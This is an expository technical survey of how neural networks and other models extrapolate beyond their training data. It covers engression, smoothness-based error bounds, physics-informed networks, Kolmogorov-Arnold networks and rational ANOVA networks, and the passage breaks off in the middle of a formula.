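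If noise is added to the input before the law is applied, some outcomes in the data come from inputs beyond the recorded range. Let g(x) = x², let the recorded inputs run from 1 to 3, and let the noise lie between -1 and 1 with a median of 0. At x = 2, the median outcome is 4 and the largest is 9. At x = 3, the median outcome is also 9. Since g is increasing, equal outcomes come from equal noisy inputs, so 2 plus the largest noise equals 3, and the largest noise is 1. The largest outcome at x = 3 is 16, so g(4) = 16, even though no recorded input exceeds 3.

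This argument uses the whole distribution of outcomes at each input. Ordinary regression with squared error learns only their average and loses the information. Engression is a network that takes x and a random number ε and returns a random outcome g(x, ε). Its loss is

E|Y - g(X, ε)| - ½·E|g(X, ε) - g(X, ε′)|,

where E denotes an average and ε′ is a second random number. The first term pulls the network's outcomes towards the observed ones. The second rewards outcomes that differ from each other, which stops the network from returning the same value every time. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the network's distribution matches the true one.

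Shen and Meinshausen prove that engression recovers g exactly up to x_max + η_max, where x_max is the edge of the data and η_max is the largest noise, so larger noise extends the range. Their theorem assumes that the noise is symmetric and is added to x before the law g is applied, and that g is smooth, curved and strictly increasing or decreasing. If the noise is instead added after g is applied, the error outside the data can be arbitrarily large, even under the same assumptions on g.

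The simulations used four different laws, with training inputs up to 2 and noise of up to about 2. Engression's median predictions were nearly identical across 20 runs up to about x = 4, while those of ordinary networks varied widely between runs as soon as x left the training range.

Shen and Meinshausen also compared methods on 590 splits of real data from fields such as climate science, biology and public health, with the test inputs outside the training range. They chose each network's settings by cross-validation and counted how often a method's squared error was more than double that of the best method. This happened in 3% of cases for engression, 11% for linear regression and 25% for ordinary networks trained on squared error. The tests used each variable in a pair to predict the other, so the assumption about noise can't have held exactly in all of them. Linear regression often came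 second, which suggests that many of these relationships were close to linear.

When noise is added after the law is applied, engression can fail fairly mildly. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, for a quadratic law observed at only two inputs, engression approaches the straight line through the two average outcomes. With the law x² + x and the inputs 1 and 3, this line is 5x - 3, which gives 27 at x = 6 instead of 42. Noise added before a curved law would spread the outcomes more widely where the law is steeper, so an equal spread at both inputs looks like evidence of a straight line. Users can partially check for this problem, since a curved trend with the same spread everywhere suggests that the noise enters after the law.

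The law also has to keep rising or keep falling, though Shen and Meinshausen note that it only has to do so within η_max on both sides of the edge of the data. The sine falls from π/2 to 3π/2, so with data up to π, noise of up to π/2 could extend the fit to 3π/2. There the sine is -1 and its Taylor polynomial is -0.44, so in principle the noise could make it possible to tell them apart. Beyond 3π/2 the sine starts to rise, and the guarantee no longer holds.

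*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (Šola, Shen and Bühlmann, 2026) uses the same idea to address the main weakness of additive models. The task is, for example, to predict the effects of drug combinations from training data on single drugs. The paper adds a term of the form g(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + η) to an additive model, with the noise η inside g. Suppose both weights are 1, and the doses and the noise each go up to 1. The single-drug data then cover inputs to g up to 2, which is the sum of the two full doses.

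Šola and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, single-drug data determine the effects of all combinations within the tested doses. The outcome has to rise or fall steadily with the noise, and the drugs have to interact through weighted sums of their doses. The proof doesn't apply if the noise is only measurement error. They report that their networks predicted unseen combinations well in synthetic and real data, but the networks don't enforce all the conditions of the proof, so the theorem doesn't guarantee those results.

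## Smooth functions from physics: how far a fit can be trusted

In physics and engineering, a more common assumption than additive effects or noisy inputs is that a quantity varies very smoothly with its inputs. Its values in one region then limit the values it can take nearby. How much this helps depends on how smooth the function is, how accurate the data are and how many variables there are.

### Bounds based on the distance between distributions

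The usual theory of distribution shift assumes much less smoothness. Its bounds have the form

error outside ≤ error inside + C · (distance between the two distributions),

where C depends on how steep the true function and the model are. The distance is often the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far we would have to move the training inputs, on average, to give them the distribution of the test inputs. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, point out that such bounds are useful only for small shifts.

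Suppose the training inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the test inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1+δ. Stretching the cube turns one distribution into the other with the least movement. This moves each coordinate by a root-mean-square distance of δ/√3, so the total distance is δ√(d/3). With 100 variables and δ = 0.1, it is 0.58. More training data can reduce the error inside the training cube to zero, but the distance stays at 0.58, so the bound never guarantees a small error outside it.

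If we know only that a function's slope is at most L, some penalty of this kind is unavoidable, because two such functions can agree on all the training inputs and still differ by 2Lδ at a distance of δ from them. A better bound requires stronger assumptions about the function.

### One variable: losing digits with distance

The stronger assumption is that the function is holomorphic, which means that, as a function of complex numbers, it has a derivative at every point in a region. This is a much stronger condition than having a derivative on the real line. The function must equal its Taylor series near each point, and if the region is connected, the function's exact values on any short interval determine it throughout the region. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are holomorphic everywhere, and Runge's function is holomorphic except at its poles. The absolute value function is not holomorphic,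 because it has a corner at zero.

Extending a function in this way is called analytic continuation. It works if the known values are exact, but *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (Trefethen, 2019) proves that if they contain even a tiny error ε, the function's value elsewhere could be anything. The sine wave and its Taylor polynomial were a mild example of this.

We can again limit the error away from the data if we also know that the function stays bounded in some region of the complex plane. If two functions are at most ½ in size there and differ by at most ε on the data, they differ by at most ε^α at another point of the region, where α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the point. For example, if we know the function to six digits on the data, we know it to 6α digits at that point.

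For data between -1 and 1, Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, give the exponent as

α(x) = 1 - log(x + √(x²-1)) / log ρ,

where ρ measures the size of the largest Bernstein ellipse in which the function is holomorphic. The function 1/(1+x²) has its poles at ±i, so ρ is 1+√2. These are the digits that remain if the data are accurate to six digits, ignoring constant factors:

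| x | α | Digits left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.29 | 1.8 |
| 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.9 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

For Runge's function, whose poles are closer, the last digit is gone by x = 1.02.

Demanet and Townsend reach this accuracy with an ordinary least-squares polynomial. They limit its degree so that the fit doesn't magnify the noise too much. In the example, the best degree is about 15, and fitting it stably takes about 1,000 equally spaced points. More points than that improve the guarantee only if the errors are random and average out.

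They also prove that no other method, including neural networks, can do asymptotically better for all functions of this kind. A method can still do better on some of these functions by assuming more about them, for instance that their only singularities are poles.

The accuracy of an extrapolation depends strongly on the region in which the function stays bounded. Trefethen considers a function known to be bounded only in a strip extending 1 unit on either side of the real axis, with the data at one end. The number of correct digits then falls by a factor of 10 for every 1.47 units along the strip. To have three correct digits at a distance of 2π, the data would need about 45,000.

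### Many variables

Adcock and colleagues extend the polynomial theory to functions of many variables, even infinitely many. They replace the added distance with a multiplying factor Δ, the most that the difference between two models in the hypothesis class can grow, as a ratio, from the training region to the test region. If the class also contains a model close to the truth in both regions, the error in the test region is at most about Δ times the error in the training region. More data can then reduce both errors towards zero, as long as Δ doesn't grow too fast.

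The training inputs are spread evenly between -1 and 1 in each variable. The test inputs can lie anywhere in a box where variable i runs from -ωᵢ to ωᵢ. The theory describes the function's smoothness with a number ε and a number bᵢ for each variable. If the ellipse for variable i extends a distance dᵢ beyond the data, the function must be holomorphic in every combination of ellipses for which the sum of bᵢdᵢ is at most ε. A small bᵢ means that the function is very smooth in variable i, as it is when that variable has little influence.

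Let ζ(ω) = ω + √(ω²-1), which is the growth factor of the Chebyshev polynomials at ω. For a number p between 0 and 1, the box is admissible if

Σ bᵢ·(ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p-1) - 1) < ε

and the products bᵢ·ζ(ωᵢ)^(2/p-1) shrink fast enough from one variable to the next. With m exact training examples, the largest error in the box then falls roughly like m^(1-1/p), apart from logarithms. For p = 2/3 this is 1/√m, and for p = 1/2 it is 1/m. A smaller p gives a faster rate but a smaller box. Within the box, the test distribution doesn't matter, and it can even lie entirely outside the training support.

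Variables with little influence make extrapolation easier because a low-degree polynomial is enough to describe their effect. A term of degree n grows roughly like ζ(ω)ⁿ outside the data, so low-degree terms stay manageable even when ω is large. For example, if the influence of variable i falls like 1/i³, starting from a small enough value, and the box lets that variable run up to √i, the hundredth variable can reach ten times its training limit. The error still falls almost like m^(-0.75), compared with m^(-2) inside the training range.

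Adcock and colleagues call this a "blessing of high dimensionality", but it arises partly because the error inside falls more slowly when there are many variables. With one variable, the error inside falls exponentially as the polynomial's degree rises, and keeping the extrapolation stable slows this to a power law. With very many variables, the error inside usually follows a power law anyway, and the error outside follows the same one if the box has equal sides and is small enough.

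The fit is still sensitive to noise. If every measurement may be off by up to χ, the theorem can guarantee an error no smaller than about χ^(2/3) for p = 1/2, so six accurate digits in the data give four in the fit. Adcock and colleagues suspect that part of this loss comes from their method, because the same formula applies inside the training range.

### Experiments with ordinary networks

Adcock and colleagues trained a standard tanh network, with 15 hidden layers of 150 units, on between 10 and 1,280 examples of a ten-variable formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. After rescaling, the formula is holomorphic up to a different limit in each variable. The limits range from 2.1 to infinity, and they replaced infinity with 10. The test boxes extended a fixed fraction of the way from the training range to these limits.

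In every box, the error fell as a power of the number of examples, but it fell more slowly in larger boxes. For a box that extends halfway to the limits, the Wasserstein distance is about 4.5 for any number of examples. The squared relative errors were far below the Wasserstein distances.

The slowdown is easier to judge from two other engineering formulas, for an electrical circuit with six variables and a piston with seven:

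| Formula | Test range | Error falls like | Examples needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | -1 to 1 | m^(-0.40) | 6 times as many |
| Circuit | -1.3 to 1.3 | m^(-0.19) | 38 times as many |
| Piston | -1 to 1 | m^(-0.44) | 5 times as many |
| Piston | -1.4 to 1.4 | m^(-0.21) | 27 times as many |

More data from the same range do help here, unlike with the ReLU network on the parabola, but they help slowly.

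The other main test used a Fourier neural operator, a network whose input and output are whole fields instead of a few numbers. Trained on 150 to 4,800 simulated examples, it learned to predict how a two-dimensional fluid evolves under the Navier-Stokes equations. The test flows started from rougher patterns than the training flows. The error again fell as a power of the number of examples, and more slowly for rougher patterns.

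This is weaker evidence about extrapolation than the wing formula. The starting patterns came from normal distributions, which give every pattern on the grid some probability density, so the rough ones were very unlikely in training but not strictly outside the training distribution's support. A similar operator for flow through porous material was tested on a larger change, from smooth random materials to materials made of uniform patches. Its error still fell, but slowly.

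### What the theorem covers

The theorem for neural networks applies to a special class of tanh networks whose hidden weights can take only certain values, chosen so that the networks imitate polynomials. Only the last layer is free. Any network in this class that minimises the training loss satisfies the bound. Constructing the class requires knowing the size of the test box in advance, but not the values bᵢ.

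The theorem doesn't cover fully connected networks with freely trained weights, or whatever solution gradient descent finds. The one-unit network 1 + tanh(k(x - 1.5)) shows why the proof can't simply be extended to such networks. For large k, it is almost zero everywhere between -1 and 1, but close to 2 at x = 2. Adding it to a good model would hardly change the training loss but would ruin the prediction at x = 2. The factor Δ is therefore infinite for ordinary tanh networks. Training didn't produce such solutions in the experiments, presumably because of how gradient descent works, but the theorem doesn't explain this.

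The theory can also underestimate how far a fit can be trusted. In a test with 32 variables and a polynomial method, the formula guarantees an error of about 1/√m only up to ω = 1.08 and doesn't guarantee convergence beyond 1.34. The error still fell at 1.6 and 1.8. Adcock and colleagues say this suggests that the condition on the box may be stricter than necessary, but note that one well-behaved function doesn't show what happens in the worst case. The assumption of holomorphy is a more basic limit, since it excludes any law with a kink or a jump.

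### Anchor functions

Smoothness limits the error only if the model uses it well. Another approach starts with any model and corrects its predictions using separate knowledge about the outer region. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (Hay and Sharon, 2026) does this with anchor functions. An anchor is a function *a* known to be within a distance δ of the true function, measured, for example, by the root-mean-square difference over the outer region. It could be a coarse simulation with a known error limit.

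All the functions within δ of the anchor form a ball, and the truth lies somewhere in it. If a fitted model g lies outside the ball, at a distance D from the anchor, the method replaces it with the nearest function in the ball,

h = a + (δ/D)·(g - a).

This step can't increase the error, because moving a point from outside a ball to the nearest point of the ball brings it closer to everything in the ball. If the correction moves the model by a distance s, the error falls by at least s·√(s/(δ+s)) and at most s. For example, if the anchor is within δ = 1 of the truth and a network is 4 away from the anchor, the correction moves it by s = 3 and reduces its error by between 2.6 and 3.

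It is hard to find a δ that is both reliable and small. When no physical limit is available, Hay and Sharon assume that the true function is a weighted sum of known basis functions, which makes it possible to calculate the largest possible ratio of the error outside the training range to the error inside it. For straight lines fitted between -1 and 1 and tested between 1 and 2, this ratio is about 2.8, so an anchor with an error of 0.01 inside the range is within about 0.028 of the truth outside it. The ratio grows quickly with the polynomial's degree, and the ball can become too large to be useful.

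They therefore also offer a smaller radius that holds with a chosen probability, assuming the anchor's error is equally likely to point in any direction in the space spanned by the basis functions. If that assumption or the list of basis functions is wrong, the ball may not contain the true function, and the correction can make the model worse. The anchor must also differ from the model, because a ball centered on the model always contains it. In tests on the Earth's magnetic field and on nonlinear oscillators, the correction reduced the error substantially.

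The same researchers had earlier trained a network to turn samples of a function into its coefficients in the known basis, using many functions generated from that basis (Hay and Sharon, 2024, *Function Extrapolation with Neural Networks and Its Application for Manifolds*). Because they knew each generated function everywhere, the loss could directly measure the error in the outer region. The later method gives up this training to obtain a guarantee.

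### Physics-informed networks past their training time

Sometimes we know the law itself, as a differential equation. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position and a time and predicts a quantity such as temperature. Its loss has one term for the mismatch with known values and another for the residual, the amount by which the prediction violates the equation. Training evaluates the residual at chosen positions and times, called collocation points.

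A physics-informed neural network (PINN) trained to satisfy an equation can stop satisfying it outside the training range. Kumar trained one on a damped oscillation, with ten measurements and 30 collocation points between t = 0 and t = 1. The PINN matched the exact solution up to t = 1, then drifted, and by t = 2 it no longer reproduced the oscillation. The equation holds at all times, but it enters the loss only at the collocation points, so past the last of them the PINN is an ordinary tanh network.

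*Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong, 2023) compares four equations, with training up to t = 0.5 and testing up to t = 1. For the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the relative error was 0.3% inside the training period and 53% outside. Predictions were also poor for the Allen-Cahn equation, which describes how materials separate into phases, but stayed close to the truth for a diffusion equation and a diffusion-reaction equation. In all four cases, the error grew exponentially with time after t = 0.5. Once the network fit well inside the training period, larger networks, longer training, more points and a different activation function made no difference to the error outside it.

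They explain the contrast by splitting each solution into waves of different lengths. In the two easy cases, all the waves shrink in height together and their proportions stay the same, whereas in the two hard cases the proportions change over time. PINNs also extrapolated well on a solution with 20 wavelengths that all shrank together, so short waves alone were not the problem.

The same results have a simpler possible explanation. Both easy solutions are a fixed shape multiplied by e^(-t), so the network only has to continue one factor, which falls slowly from 0.61 at t = 0.5 to 0.37 at t = 1. When Fesser and colleagues made this factor fall faster, the error outside the training range grew. With only four main equations, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

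Collocation points require no measurements, because the correct residual is always zero. Anyone who knows in advance which times matter can therefore place points there. Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025) did part of this in *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*. They trained up to t = 0.5, retrained the last layer on 80 points between 0.5 and 0.8, and tested from 0.8 to 1. Together with better activation functions, this reduced the relative error from 0.20 to 0.12 for the Allen-Cahn equation and from 0.09 to 0.06 for the Burgers equation. The activation functions alone reduced the Allen-Cahn error to 0.16. The rest of the improvement came with points closer to the test period, so it is little evidence of how well PINNs extrapolate.

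Training on related problems gave a clearer improvement. Fesser and colleagues first trained a network on Burgers equations with three viscosities, then retrained only its last layer for a fourth. This reduced the error outside the training period by 51% on average, even though neither stage trained on times past t = 0.5. When the first stage covered times up to t = 1, the reduction was 82%. In both versions, the fit inside the training period got worse.

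PINNs have also had some success on real physics problems. The review *The Machine Learning Approach to Moment Closure Relations for Plasma* (2025) reports that Qin and colleagues trained one on the early part of a one-dimensional plasma simulation, and that it correctly predicted how waves in the plasma die away later. The review adds that more complex dynamics, especially fast oscillations, remain difficult.

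The most direct remedy is to give the network the right tail. Many heated or flowing systems settle into a steady state, which is often cheaper to compute than the whole path towards it. Poudel, Kadeethum and Lee (2026), in *Enhancing neural network extrapolation in thermo-fluid systems using steady-state solutions*, write the prediction as

u(x,t) = uₛ(x) + f(t)·g(x,t),

where uₛ is the steady state, f is a function that decays to zero, such as an exponential, and g is the network. As long as g stays bounded, the prediction must approach the steady state. In tests ranging from a heated rod to three-dimensional heat flow between a fluid and a solid, this form extrapolated much better than networks without it.

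The settling soil in Kumar's earlier example fits this form exactly, with uₛ = 100 mm, f = e^(-0.5t) and g = -100 mm. A tanh network in this form could no longer level off at 60 mm. It could still be wrong at year 10, because the form fixes only the final value and no data constrain the network's output g after year 2.

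## Spline-based networks beyond their grid

A more general way to change a network's tails is to change the functions that make it up. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs), which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KAN*, learn these functions from the data, usually as splines. The splines can fit the data very closely, but they are zero outside a limited range of inputs, so most of what the network has learned has no effect there.

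### How a KAN computes

A KAN learns a one-variable function on each connection, and its units only add up their inputs. An MLP instead has a weight on each connection and a fixed activation function in each unit. KANs are named after Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, whose theorem states that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from sums and one-variable functions. The functions in the theorem can be too jagged to learn, so KANs use more layers and smoother functions.

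For example, a KAN can multiply two numbers with two hidden units, because

xy = ½(x+y)² - ½(x²+y²).

One hidden unit computes x + y and the other computes x² + y². The connections to the output then apply ½u² to the first and -½u to the second.

The function on each connection is

φ(x) = w_b·SiLU(x) + w_s·Σ cᵢBᵢ(x).

The first part is a fixed base function, SiLU(x) = x/(1+e⁻ˣ), which looks much like GELU. It approaches x when x is large and positive, and zero when x is large and negative. The second part is a weighted sum of B-splines, which are short bumps made of polynomial pieces, normally cubic. Training adjusts w_b, w_s and the coefficients cᵢ.

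The B-splines are defined on a grid that divides an interval into G cells. A B-spline of degree k spans k+1 cells, and its pieces meet at points called knots. Liu and colleagues add k extra knots on each side of the grid, which gives G+k B-splines. For cubic splines on five cells between -1 and 1, each 0.4 wide, *API 5*, a page of the documentation for their software pykan, lists knots from -2.2 to 2.2.

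### Past the last knot

Three B-splines are nonzero between x = 1 and 1.4, two between 1.4 and 1.8, and one between 1.8 and 2.2. Beyond 2.2 they are all zero, whatever their coefficients, and only w_b·SiLU(x) remains.

The parabola shows what this does to a prediction. Take a KAN with a single connection, w_b = 0 and w_s = 1. If the B-spline centred at m has the coefficient m² - 0.4²/3, the spline equals x² exactly between -1 and 1. Outside the grid it gives:

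| x | x² | Spline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.37 |
| 1.4 | 1.96 | 1.43 |
| 1.8 | 3.24 | 0.32 |
| 2.2 | 4.84 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 0 |

The spline keeps rising for a short distance and then collapses. *Are Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks (KANs) Suitable for Imbalanced Data Classification?* (2025) describes versions that repeat the end knots instead of adding new ones further out. In these versions, the spline drops from 1 to 0 immediately after x = 1.

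If w_b isn't zero, the prediction at x = 10 is about 10·w_b. The data barely constrain w_b, because the B-splines can approximate SiLU to within 0.001 between -1 and 1 and so compensate for almost any value. Two KANs with w_b = 1 and w_b = -1 can fit the parabola about equally well, yet they predict 10 and -10 at x = 10, where the true value is 100.

Deep KANs have similar tails. Far out in a fixed direction, the output of each first-layer connection becomes linear or constant, so the hidden units' outputs do too. The same happens in each later layer. The tails are therefore straight lines, like those of the GELU networks fitted to the parabola, but their slopes depend on poorly determined base weights.

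### Hidden layers and grid updates

An input to a hidden layer can fall outside the grid even when the network's input is within the normal range. In the multiplication example, if x and y each lie between -1 and 1, their sum can reach 2. If the next grid also runs from -1 to 1, only one B-spline is nonzero at 2, and its value there is 0.02. If the base function contributed nothing, that B-spline's coefficient would have to be about 96 to produce the correct output, ½·2² = 2.

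Bodner, Tepsich and colleagues (2025) observed in *Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that the outputs of one layer left the next layer's default grid. They point out that if most values land outside the grid, the KAN behaves like an MLP with SiLU activations. Gradient descent can't fix this by adjusting the spline, because the gradient for each spline coefficient cᵢ is proportional to its basis function Bᵢ(x), which is zero outside the grid. According to Moradzadeh, Veccham and colleagues (2024) in *Want to Train KANs at Scale?*, training can stall for this reason.

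Liu and colleagues' remedy is to move the grids during training. Moody and Usevitch (2025) describe the procedure in *Automatic Grid Updates for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks using Layer Histograms*:

1. Run a batch of training examples through the network and sort the values that reach each grid.
2. Compute the current splines at those values.
3. Lay a new grid over the values, with evenly spaced points, points that follow the density of the data, or a blend of the two.
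4. Choose new coefficients so that the new splines match the old ones as closely as possible.

*Adaptive Training of Grid-Dependent Physics-Informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) explains that the new grid runs from the smallest value in the batch to the largest. In an example in *API 5*, the grid starts out covering -1 to 1, and inputs between -10 and 10 stretch it to cover that range. It still has five cells, so each widens from 0.4 to 4. The error of a cubic spline can grow with the fourth power of the cell width, so the error on the same smooth function could be up to 10,000 times larger unless the user adds cells.

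A single faulty value can do similar damage. If a value of 100 appears among values between -1 and 1, an evenly spaced grid of five cells stretched to include it puts all the normal values into one cell. Moody and Usevitch therefore count how many values fall inside and outside each grid, and stretch the grid only when enough fall outside. The same counts can flag unfamiliar inputs after training. Patel and Priamvada note in *Systematic Study of Grid Adaptation Strategies in Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* that pykan stops updating the grid after 50 training steps, so values can still drift outside it later.

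Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* that the original KAN applies a tanh after each hidden layer to keep hidden values on the grid. The original paper, by Liu and colleagues, instead describes units that only add their inputs. Liu and colleagues tried normalising the inputs to each layer, but found that this worked less well than moving the grids.

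Grid updates keep the training data on the grid, but they don't help with extrapolation. Suppose someone updates the grid of a trained KAN using new inputs up to x = 10, without knowing the correct outputs. The last step of the update copies the old spline, which is zero beyond 2.2, so the new spline will be close to zero there too.

Starting with a very wide grid doesn't help either. B-splines that are zero at every training example keep their starting coefficients unless weight penalties change them. Liu and colleagues draw these coefficients at random, typically with a standard deviation of 0.1. Where the grid has no training data, the prediction is therefore the base function plus small random fluctuations.

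Moradzadeh and colleagues removed the edge of the grid. They used a small MLP that takes the position of a group of cells and produces the spline coefficients for that group, so there are B-splines at every input. Outside the training data, however, the MLP has to extrapolate those coefficients. Their test on a differential equation for population growth isn't evidence about extrapolation, because the training points covered the whole range from -5 to 5 on which they compared the solutions.

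### Is this Runge's phenomenon?

*Rational ANOVA Networks* attributes the failure of KANs outside the grid to Runge's phenomenon, although low-degree splines are a standard way to avoid that problem. In the experiment behind the claim, the KAN's error inside the interval was only 0.000018, so large oscillations there are unlikely. B-splines fall to zero outside the grid, which is enough to explain a failure there.

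Each spline is made of cubic pieces, but stacking layers multiplies the degrees, so a three-layer KAN can have pieces of degree 27. Pieces of such high degree can oscillate, but the oscillation would have to occur inside the grid, and it isn't needed to explain why the prediction collapses outside the grid.

KANs can also have larger errors near the edge of the data. *Physics-informed Kolmogorov-Arnold Network with Chebyshev Polynomials for Fluid Mechanics* (2024) reports such errors in predicted flows. It attributes them partly to linear dependence between the B-splines, but B-splines on a grid with distinct knots are linearly independent. It also notes that splines can oscillate severely when the points are very unevenly spaced, which is a risk when a grid follows the data.

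A simpler cause may be that the data barely determine the outermost coefficient. In the example with five cells, the last B-spline overlaps the grid only between 0.6 and 1, where its value is at most 1/6. An error of 0.6 in its coefficient therefore changes the fit inside the grid by at most 0.1, but changes the prediction at x = 1.4 by 0.4.

Liu and colleagues saw something similar in a test with two input variables. The typical error fell almost as fast as the 1/G⁴ their theory predicts, but a few points had much larger errors, and the root-mean-square error fell only as fast as 1/G³. They suspected boundary effects. The problem is much milder than Runge's phenomenon, where adding points makes the error grow.

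### Chebyshev, Fourier and Gaussian versions

A KAN can use other functions in place of B-splines. Noorizadegan and colleagues list dozens of versions, and the formulas determine their tails:

| Basis | Function on each connection | Far to the right |
|---|---|---|
| B-splines with SiLU | w_b·SiLU(x) + w_s·Σ cᵢBᵢ(x) | line with slope w_b |
| Chebyshev after tanh | Σ cₖTₖ(tanh x) | constant Σ cₖ |
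| Fourier | Σ (aₖcos kx + bₖsin kx) | repeats every 2π |
| Gaussian | Σ wᵢexp(-((x-gᵢ)/ε)²) | zero |
| Normalised Gaussian | Gaussian sum divided by the sum of the unweighted Gaussians | constant, the last wᵢ |

Chebyshev polynomials grow quickly outside -1 to 1, so most versions of these networks that use them first squash the input with a tanh. As x grows, tanh x approaches 1, where every Chebyshev polynomial equals 1, so the output approaches the sum of the coefficients. As x goes to negative infinity, tanh x approaches -1, where Tₖ is 1 for even k and -1 for odd k, so the output approaches a different constant.

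The squashing bounds the output, but the height of the plateau can be far off. If the data run from -1 to 1, tanh x covers only -0.76 to 0.76, while the plateau depends on the polynomial's value at 1. The network therefore still extrapolates a polynomial, but over a shorter distance. By the growth formula from the section on Runge's function, a degree-8 polynomial that is off by at most 0.001 on the data can be off by 0.24 on the plateau.

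In a Fourier KAN, every function in the first layer repeats every 2π, so the whole network does too. If it fits the parabola y = x² between -1 and 1, it predicts 0 at x = 2π, where the true value is 39.5. The training data also don't determine its predictions between 1 and 2π - 1. One version, KAF, learns the frequencies and adds a GELU, so its tail is a straight line plus waves.

Gaussian functions never reach exactly zero, but they fade about as fast as B-splines. If the last centre is at 1 and both the spacing and the width ε are 0.4, the last Gaussian has fallen to e⁻⁹, or about 0.0001, at x = 2.2. Many Gaussian KANs also include a SiLU, which then dominates the output, as in the original design.

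The normalised version divides the weighted sum of the Gaussians by their unweighted sum. Both sums shrink beyond the grid, but the last Gaussian shrinks most slowly. At x = 2 it is already about 400 times as large as the one before it, so the ratio is almost exactly the last weight. The output therefore approaches a constant, whereas without the division it would approach zero.

In a deep KAN made only of plain Gaussians, the first hidden units all approach zero when every input is far from the data. The later layers then output whatever they compute from zeros, so the prediction becomes constant. The image classifiers that reverted to their best constant output behaved similarly, but there is no reason for the KAN's constant to match the average of the training data.

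### Measured extrapolation

Liu, Lei and Ren (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in nuclear binding energy prediction*, used KANs to predict the energy that holds atomic nuclei together. They trained the networks on 2,856 nuclei and tested them on another 600 chosen at random. Their best KAN received 11 inputs, including the numbers of protons and neutrons, and had a root-mean-square error of 0.26 MeV over all 3,456 nuclei, most of which have binding energies of hundreds of MeV or more.

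The study compared the KANs with FRDM2012, an established physics-based model, on nuclei outside the data. For chains of calcium, zirconium, neodymium and mercury isotopes, the KANs' predictions stayed close to FRDM2012's for ten neutrons past the known nuclei. Across a larger set of 9,138 nuclei, many of the differences were within 50 MeV for the better KANs, but the differences grew in regions far from the data. FRDM2012 is also extrapolating for nuclei outside the data, so the differences there measure disagreement between the two models, not the KANs' error.

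The test on isotope chains was also easier than it sounds. Even with ten more neutrons, these isotopes have fewer neutrons than the heaviest nuclei in the data, and their proton numbers are within the data's range too. Only the combination of the two inputs is new. A KAN's first layer applies a separate function to each input, so the splines for both could still work.

Liu, Lei and Ren attribute the larger differences partly to the polynomial behaviour of B-splines at the edges. With the standard knots, the splines behave this way for only k cells beyond the grid and are zero after that. In both regions, their shape gives no information about nuclear physics.

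They also replaced the learned splines of a smaller KAN with simple formulas, such as powers, which don't stop at the edge of a grid. Predictions outside the data became more stable, but the error on known nuclei rose from 0.66 to 4.2 MeV.

A small direct comparison, *Spline KAN Pocket*, gave a KAN and a tanh MLP the same number of parameters (641) and training steps. The KAN used straight pieces instead of cubic ones. Both learned a function on a square and then made predictions in a ring around it:

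| Model | Error inside the square | Error in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| KAN | 0.0075 | 0.991 |
| Tanh MLP | 0.0192 | 0.606 |

The KAN was more than twice as accurate as the MLP inside the square, but its error in the ring was about 60% larger. This is a single test on one kind of task, and a KAN with a SiLU could do better than a tanh network on a target that grows linearly, because the tanh network's output levels off.

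## Rational units and the test on Runge's function

A rational function is one polynomial divided by another. It continues past the edge of a grid, where a B-spline stops, and unlike a polynomial, it can level off or decay far from the data. *Rational ANOVA Networks* proposes networks of nearly rational units to remedy the "boundary instability" of KANs. In the paper's main extrapolation test, on Runge's function 1/(1+25x²), the rational network was almost as accurate outside the training range as inside it.

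### How the unit works

A Rational ANOVA Network (RAN) applies a learned function to each input x. The core of this function is

r̃(x) = p(x) / (1 + softplus(q(x)) + ε),

where p and q are polynomials with learned coefficients and ε is a tiny positive number. Softplus(u) is ln(1+eᵘ). It is close to u when u is large and positive, and close to zero when u is large and negative. Because softplus is never negative, the denominator always exceeds 1, and no real input can make the unit infinite.

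A gate α then mixes the result with the unchanged input:

r(x) = x + α(r̃(x) - x) = (1-α)x + αr̃(x).

Training starts with α near 0, so each unit at first passes on its input almost unchanged and becomes more curved as α grows. Training could diverge without the positive denominator, and the final accuracy was substantially lower without the gate.

The network adds up functions of single inputs and of selected pairs:

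f(x) = Σ rᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ rᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The name comes from ANOVA (analysis of variance), a statistical method that separates the effects of single factors from those of their combinations. A single layer of this kind can't represent a product of three inputs, but a network can stack several layers. On a simple target made of four sines and the product x₁x₂, including all six pairs of inputs reduced the mean squared error from 0.245 to 0.0012.

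### The reported result

*Rational ANOVA Networks* compares a ReLU network, a KAN and a RAN, all trained on Runge's function between -1 and 1. These are their mean squared errors:

| Model | From -1 to 1 | Outside, up to ±2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU network | 0.00025 | 0.11 |
| KAN | 0.000018 | 0.45 |
| RAN | 0.00000012 | 0.00000015 |

Outside the training range, the RAN's root mean squared error was about 0.0004. The ReLU network's was 0.33 and the KAN's was 0.67, both much larger than Runge's function itself, which never exceeds 0.04 there.

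The paper links to a code repository and lists some settings for the RAN. The polynomials p and q had degrees 4 and 3, and the training method was L-BFGS, which uses information about the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. For this test, the paper gives no error bars or number of runs, and it omits the sizes of the two competing models.

### How well simple guesses do

Runge's function is so small outside the training range that a model can score well there without having learned much. Predicting zero everywhere gives a mean squared error of

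(1/1.5) · ∫ dx/(1+25x²)², from x = 1 to x = 2.5,

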